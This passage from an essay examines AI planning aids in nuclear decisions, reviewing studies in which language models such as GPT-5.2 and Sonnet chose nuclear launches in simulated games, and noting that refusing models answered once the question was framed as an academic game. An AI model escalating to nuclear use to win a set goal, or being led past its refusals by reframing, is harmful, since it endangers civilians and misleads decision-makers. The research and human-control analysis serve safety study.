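| English | English | 93 per cent |
| Japanese | English | 80 per cent |
| English | Japanese | 37 per cent |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7 per cent |

The language of the reasoning mattered most. Without any instruction about how to reason, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs. Telling it to write out its analysis in English more than doubled that rate, although the instruction had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

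Sonnet's reasoning often included moral terms that were not in the prompt, more often in Japanese than in English. In the English runs where Alpha was winning easily, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 whose reasoning contained such terms and in 11 of the 17 whose reasoning did not. This does not prove that moral reasoning prevented launches, because the same process may have produced both the words and the decision.

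Touchent suggests that Japanese training text connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. That is plausible, but Hiroshima, written in Japanese, appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. The translation, which a Claude model produced, cannot explain the fall from 93 to 37 per cent, because both conditions used the same English prompt apart from the instruction about which language to reason in.

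### Whether the answers express values

All three studies tested GPT-5.2, and each gives a different impression of how readily it escalates. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs for every language and situation, reached 450 in almost two thirds of its games in Payne's study, and chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in the benchmark.

One explanation is that GPT-5.2 mostly pursues whatever goal the prompt sets. Touchent told it to win, and launching always won. People do the same in strategy games, and we don't assume that a player who destroys a city on a screen would do so in office. But a person knows when the deaths are real, whereas a planning aid receives both games and real crises as data and text. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as an academic game. If describing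 the decision differently is enough to get a model to answer, an official could do the same, perhaps without meaning to.

If a model has stable values, its choices should stay much the same when only irrelevant details change, and should change when something morally important does. The language it reasons in is irrelevant, and so is repeating the question. By that standard, many of these models do not have stable values on nuclear use. However, Sonnet's launch rate in English fell from 97 to 40 per cent as the launch became less necessary for victory, so its answers did depend on something morally important. Varying the number of people who would die would be a more direct test, but none of the three studies did so systematically.

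A model that gives different answers to the same prompt may still have values. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tendency, such as advising restraint nine times out of ten, may be visible only across many runs. The National Academies found that people also waver on unfamiliar choices, and a person torn between two options may care deeply about both. However, a president would normally see only one answer and could not tell whether it was the model's usual one.

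Officers could run the planning aid ten times and tell the president that it ranked a strike first in six runs. This would show how unstable the ranking was, but a consistent ranking could still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Claude's refusal to start a strategic nuclear war is the best candidate for a stable value in Payne's games. Over its 14 games, Claude reached exactly 850 ten times but never 1,000. The LessWrong post attributes some of this to luck, because an accident of two steps at 850 would have taken Claude to 1,000. Even if the limit was real, it allowed Claude to threaten cities and fire tactical nuclear weapons. Payne notes that Cold War writing on strategy, which was probably in the training text, often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Claude may therefore have learned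 its limit from strategists rather than from the public's horror of any nuclear use.

It is also unclear whether people would behave better. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real crises did not follow the rules of his simulation, and he accepts that 80 years without a nuclear war may partly reflect luck. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a wide range of them. Touchent did not compare models with people either. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game about the United States and China and found that models could be more aggressive, but the game had no nuclear options. Other researchers have put people through simulated launches, but under different rules.

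It would be fairer to compare the models with officials who played Payne's game with the same scoring and accidents. If the officials also escalated in nearly every game, the rules would explain much of the models' escalation. If they stopped earlier than the models did, that would be stronger evidence that the models lack a restraint that people have.

The results may not carry over to newer models. Payne expected developers to soon replace the models he tested, perhaps with ones that behave differently, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they used. A planning aid would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its advice. Before approving an aid, procurement officials could test it on many versions of a false warning, varying the country, language, deadline and number of civilians near the target. They could also let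 it recommend checking the sensors first.

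## Whether a person in the loop still exercises judgement

A president under pressure may follow a planning aid's advice without really judging it, however carefully officials have tested the aid. The human in the loop would then have little influence on the outcome.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to tell whether a person is in control. They point out that someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. In their view, meaningful human control requires a system to meet two conditions:

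- Tracking: the system, including its operators and displays, responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them to account for its effects.

The two philosophers wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but the conditions also suit software that only advises.

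### Applying the test to the invented case

The tracking condition draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an example in which a television viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the belief is true, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

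A warning system can be right by luck in the same way. Researchers found that a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had some. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the invented case, the display would have shown the radar agreeing with the satellites whether or not there was anything for the radar to detect, because the radar track was copied.

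Tracing fails too, in a way that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven anticipated. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has all the understanding that tracing requires. In the invented case, the engineer knew about the gap-filling feature and the president knew who would answer for the strike, but arguably nobody knew both.

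The philosophers accept that it may be unreasonable to expect one person to understand so much, since pilots rely on mechanics and designers whose work they could never check in full. But they think operators have a duty to find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that possible. The warning officers could have asked how the system handled missing radar data, and the designers should have made the answer easy to find.

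A decision can pass the test and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians is a murderer, even if the weapon is fully under the commander's control.

### What stopped the false alarms of 1960 and 1983

Two false alarms from the Cold War are the usual evidence that a person in the loop makes a difference.

| | Thule, Greenland, 5 October 1960 | Serpukhov-15, near Moscow, 26 September 1983 |
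|---|---|---|
| The warning | A radar reported a missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty | Satellites reported one missile, then four more, with the highest reliability rating |
| Who assessed it | Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer |
| What procedure required | Evaluate the warning and inform the military leadership | Verify the warning and report to superiors, who would tell the General Staff |
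| Reasons for doubt | The Soviet leader was in New York, and the radar was new | There were only five missiles, and no radar had confirmed them |
| The cause | Radar echoes from the moon | Sunlight reflected onto infrared sensors |

The Thule radar had been operating for about a week. Slemon asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was at the United Nations in New York, an odd place for him to be during a Soviet attack on the United States. Accounts differ on how alarmed NORAD's staff were and how quickly they dismissed the warning. But Slemon's question is a good example of human judgement, because no computer could have found the answer in the radar data.

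Petrov had more reasons for doubt. Unal and colleagues report that he checked other satellites, whose data matched the warning, but that bad weather prevented a visual check. He thought the United States would not attack from a single base or with so few missiles. The high reliability rating made him suspicious, because he did not think a warning could be that reliable in those conditions. He also knew that the Soviet military had rushed the satellites into service, and he had spent several weeks fixing faults in the main computer.

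Orlando says that Petrov kept the warning from his superiors, but Unal and colleagues say that he reported it to them as a false alarm, which makes his departure from procedure less dramatic. He kept no log, for which he was later reprimanded, so historians depend largely on interviews he gave years afterwards. The system may have alerted the General Staff automatically before he decided. Soviet policy was probably to wait for more evidence than a satellite warning before launching, so a mistake by Petrov might not have led to war.

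All of these reasons concerned whether the attack was real. Neither man is known to have decided that retaliation would be wrong even after a real attack, so the cases are weak evidence that conscience restrains people in a nuclear crisis. But technical doubt alone may not have settled Petrov's decision. He later put the chance of a real attack at "50/50", and at even odds the evidence favours neither report, so he still had to choose which mistake to risk. Reporting a false alarm at those odds makes sense for someone who thinks wrongly confirming an attack would be worse than wrongly dismissing one, which is a value judgement.

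Petrov also comes close to meeting the tracing condition, because he understood the equipment and knew he would have to answer for his report. The officers in the invented case lacked most of the clues that helped Slemon and Petrov, because the salvo was large, radar appeared to confirm it and the two countries were already at war.

### Why near misses are a biased sample

If an officer had confirmed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, historians might have no archives or interviews to study. The surviving record would therefore look reassuring whether officers were good or fairly bad at catching false alarms. Suppose they catch each serious false alarm 90 per cent of the time, and a mistake always leads to war. They would have about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten alarms without a war. If they caught 99 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

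Mistakes with conventional weapons leave survivors who can investigate, and they show people failing in several ways:

- On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Ground controllers had confused it with an American spy plane. According to Unal and colleagues, the pilot reported flashing lights, but this did not raise doubts on the ground.
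- The American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 was the USS *Vincennes*. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.
- In 2003, an American Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to errors in its automated tracking and identification, and partly to an organisation that relied on the automated settings by default.

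A warning officer has to avoid trusting the machine too much, as people did in the Patriot accidents, and trusting it too little, as people did on the *Vincennes*. Psychologists call the second error algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a computer's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested both errors on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied what they told participants about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

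People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described.

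If the pattern holds for leaders, a short briefing on AI could make a sceptical president too trusting. But Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by noting that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and their results may not apply to a president deciding on a nuclear strike.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. The cadets were less prone to bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

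West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, so training may explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended an American military academy, while the comparison group was drawn from the public in nine countries. The cadets also took the survey at least 22 months after the public did, by which time AI chatbots had become much more familiar. Neither group was actually deciding whether to kill hundreds of thousands of people.

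More accurate warning software could make officers more likely to err. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old warning system raises ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch 99 per cent of them. On average, they miss 0.1 false alarms. A new system raises only one false alarm in a decade, but the officers have come to trust it and would catch it only 80 per cent of the time. They now miss 0.2 on average, twice as many as before.

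### Pressure to agree with the machine

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that advisory AI can undermine human control even though a person still makes the decision. They want decision-makers to be able to check the software's detections, form a considered view of its recommendation and foresee the effects of following it.

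Some writers doubt that AI will give nuclear leaders more time to exercise judgement. A good test record does not show whether a particular warning is one of the system's rare mistakes. AI can also make errors that no human observer would make, and its reasoning is often opaque, so officers would need time to check an alarming result. If the software gave a warning three minutes sooner but officers needed four extra minutes to check it, the president would have one minute less to decide.

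Checking may also be bad for an officer's career. Someone who overrides the system and is wrong will take the blame personally, while someone who follows it can blame the software. Amoroso and colleagues add that people tend to build the most coherent story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing, a habit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. In the invented case, the display contained everything needed for a coherent story about an attack, but the missing fact was in the engineer's report.

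Their main evidence from a real war comes from disputed reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Unnamed Israeli sources said in these reports that software had raised the number of potential targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. On either account, commanders strongly influenced how much human review protected civilians.

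### A simulated launch decision

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, in which the participant plays an American president. Early-warning systems report incoming nuclear missiles. The participant has 15 minutes to respond and can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes.

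Weiner and Kütt recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* quotes Kütt as saying that most participants up to then had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. VRScout's *VR Game Lets You Launch (Or Not Launch) A Nuclear Strike* reports that Weiner thought some chose an option just to get the experience over with.

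The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would decide rationally during an incoming attack. Weiner and Kütt (2025) released transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other scholars can examine this conclusion.

A participant who launches to end the stress is in the loop but is not acting on any reason for a strike. The menu of options and the deadline seem to have been enough to cause this without any AI. Participants knew that nobody would die, and they may have expected a game about nuclear launches to include a launch, so the results are a poor guide to how often real presidents would launch. The results do suggest that time pressure can lead people to decide without deliberating.

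People may also approve of nuclear strikes without such pressure. Scientific American describes a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which Americans considered a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 American troops. Approval fell only from about 56 per cent when the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians to 48 per cent when it would kill two million. In both versions, about 59 per cent would support a president who ordered it.

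These results set a low standard for AI advice to meet, but AI advice could still make matters worse. Some scholars cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who depend on computers feel less responsible for their decisions. A launch might feel less weighty to a president who was only agreeing to a ranked recommendation. Neither the launch simulation nor the Iran survey tested this. Researchers could do so by giving a planning aid to half the participants in a simulation like Weiner and Kütt's, then comparing how often each group launched and how responsible its members felt.

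### What leaders can imagine

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, thinks generative AI could change how leaders picture a crisis before they decide anything. He distinguishes forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which explores possible futures to prepare leaders for surprises. Generative AI can do both at once by producing a vivid account of what an enemy might do and attaching a probability to it. Leaders may then mistake an imagined scenario for a prediction.

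Johnson expects three harmful effects. Planners who repeatedly see simulations of nuclear escalation may come to regard it as normal and prepare for it. Software may label an ambiguous move as hostile and make the label look certain. And each side's precautions may confirm the other side's simulations.

He illustrates this with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. One officer suggests that China may only be making a show of force, but the admiral fears having to explain to Congress how Guam was lost. American forces disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an attack and estimates a 91 per cent chance of one, so China readies its missiles. The American system then raises its estimate to 95 per cent, although neither side had planned to attack.

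The story illustrates the mechanism, but it is not evidence that leaders would behave this way. Johnson wrote his scenarios with help from language models, partly to expose the models' assumptions. Such loops can also form without generative AI. Unal and colleagues write that during the Soviet search for signs of an American first strike in the early 1980s, intelligence officers sent back inflated reports, which increased the demand for reports and deepened Soviet fears.

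Holmes and Wheeler are more optimistic, since they think AI could help leaders consider an adversary's other motives. Johnson accepts that good design and institutions could make AI a source of restraint. He also cites a 2024 war game about Taiwan in which leaders took longer to decide because they examined the AI's reasoning. He treats the delay as a possible danger, but it also suggests that people do not always give up their own judgement when an AI presents its advice confidently.

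Whether a person in the loop still exercises judgement may depend largely on whether the software presents one interpretation or several. In the invented case, if the planning aid had described both an attack on the American missile fields and a conventional salvo within the region, the president might have asked which one the radar data supported.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an American rescue pilot who had served in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It maintained that missile officers did not need to know the answer, but Hering replied that he did because he was a human being.

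The codes that reach a missile crew show that an order is authentic, but they don't show that the president is sane. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test, the crew are in the loop, but the launch procedure is designed not to respond to their moral reasons, since a launch can go ahead without any crew member who refuses.

The Air Force had a serious argument. If every crew had to be satisfied that the president was sane, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and unelected officers could overrule an elected president. Crews underground also lack the information to judge. But this is only a reason for missile crews not to answer Hering's question. Somebody closer to the president would still have to answer it, and the Pentagon officers who receive the order check the president's identity without assessing whether the president is sane.

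In the summer of 1974, shortly before Richard Nixon resigned, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal authority to do so, and it is uncertain whether commanders would have obeyed him.

AI advice extends Hering's question from the president's sanity to the president's beliefs. A missile officer in the hypothetical case might have trusted the president's sanity completely and still have wanted to know whether the president believed something false.

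### Remedies

More time helps most if new evidence can arrive in that time, as it would have by minute 30 in the invented case. Another two minutes with the same display would probably have helped much less. Weiner and Kütt's participants wanted more information as well as relief from the pressure, so a longer deadline without better information might only prolong the stress.

A display can show what a probability depends on. In the invented case, it could have given a 97 per cent chance of attack if the radar track was independent and about 3 per cent if it was not. The officers would then have known to check whether the track was independent, which they could not have learned from a vague warning that the system may be wrong. Since Horowitz and Kahn found that people respond to how competent an adviser is said to be, the display could also carry a notice that nobody had ever tested the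 planning aid in a nuclear war.

Commanders could appoint an officer to argue that each warning is false, using sources that do not pass through the fusion system. That officer could ask, as Slemon did, where the enemy's leaders are. A second AI system trained on the same data would be a poor substitute, because both systems might make the same mistake. The officer would need protection from blame for reasonable mistakes. Even so, leaders might learn to ignore an officer who always objects, and the argument would use up time during a real attack.

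The West Point results give some support to training. If consistently accurate systems make people careless, exercises should include convincing false warnings, so that officers practise catching them. The training tape that caused the false alarm of November 1979 shows why such exercises must stay separate from the live system. Presidents would have to take part too, because training a warning officer well does not make a president less prone to automation bias.

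Shared authority would answer Hering more directly. Congress could require another official, such as the defence secretary, to agree before the president used nuclear weapons first. That official could stop an irrational president, and with no attack incoming there should be time to consult. Requiring agreement during an apparent attack would be riskier, because an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing or isolating either person. A second vote would also do little to prevent a shared mistake. In the invented case, the defence secretary would probably have been on the same call, looking at the same copied radar track.
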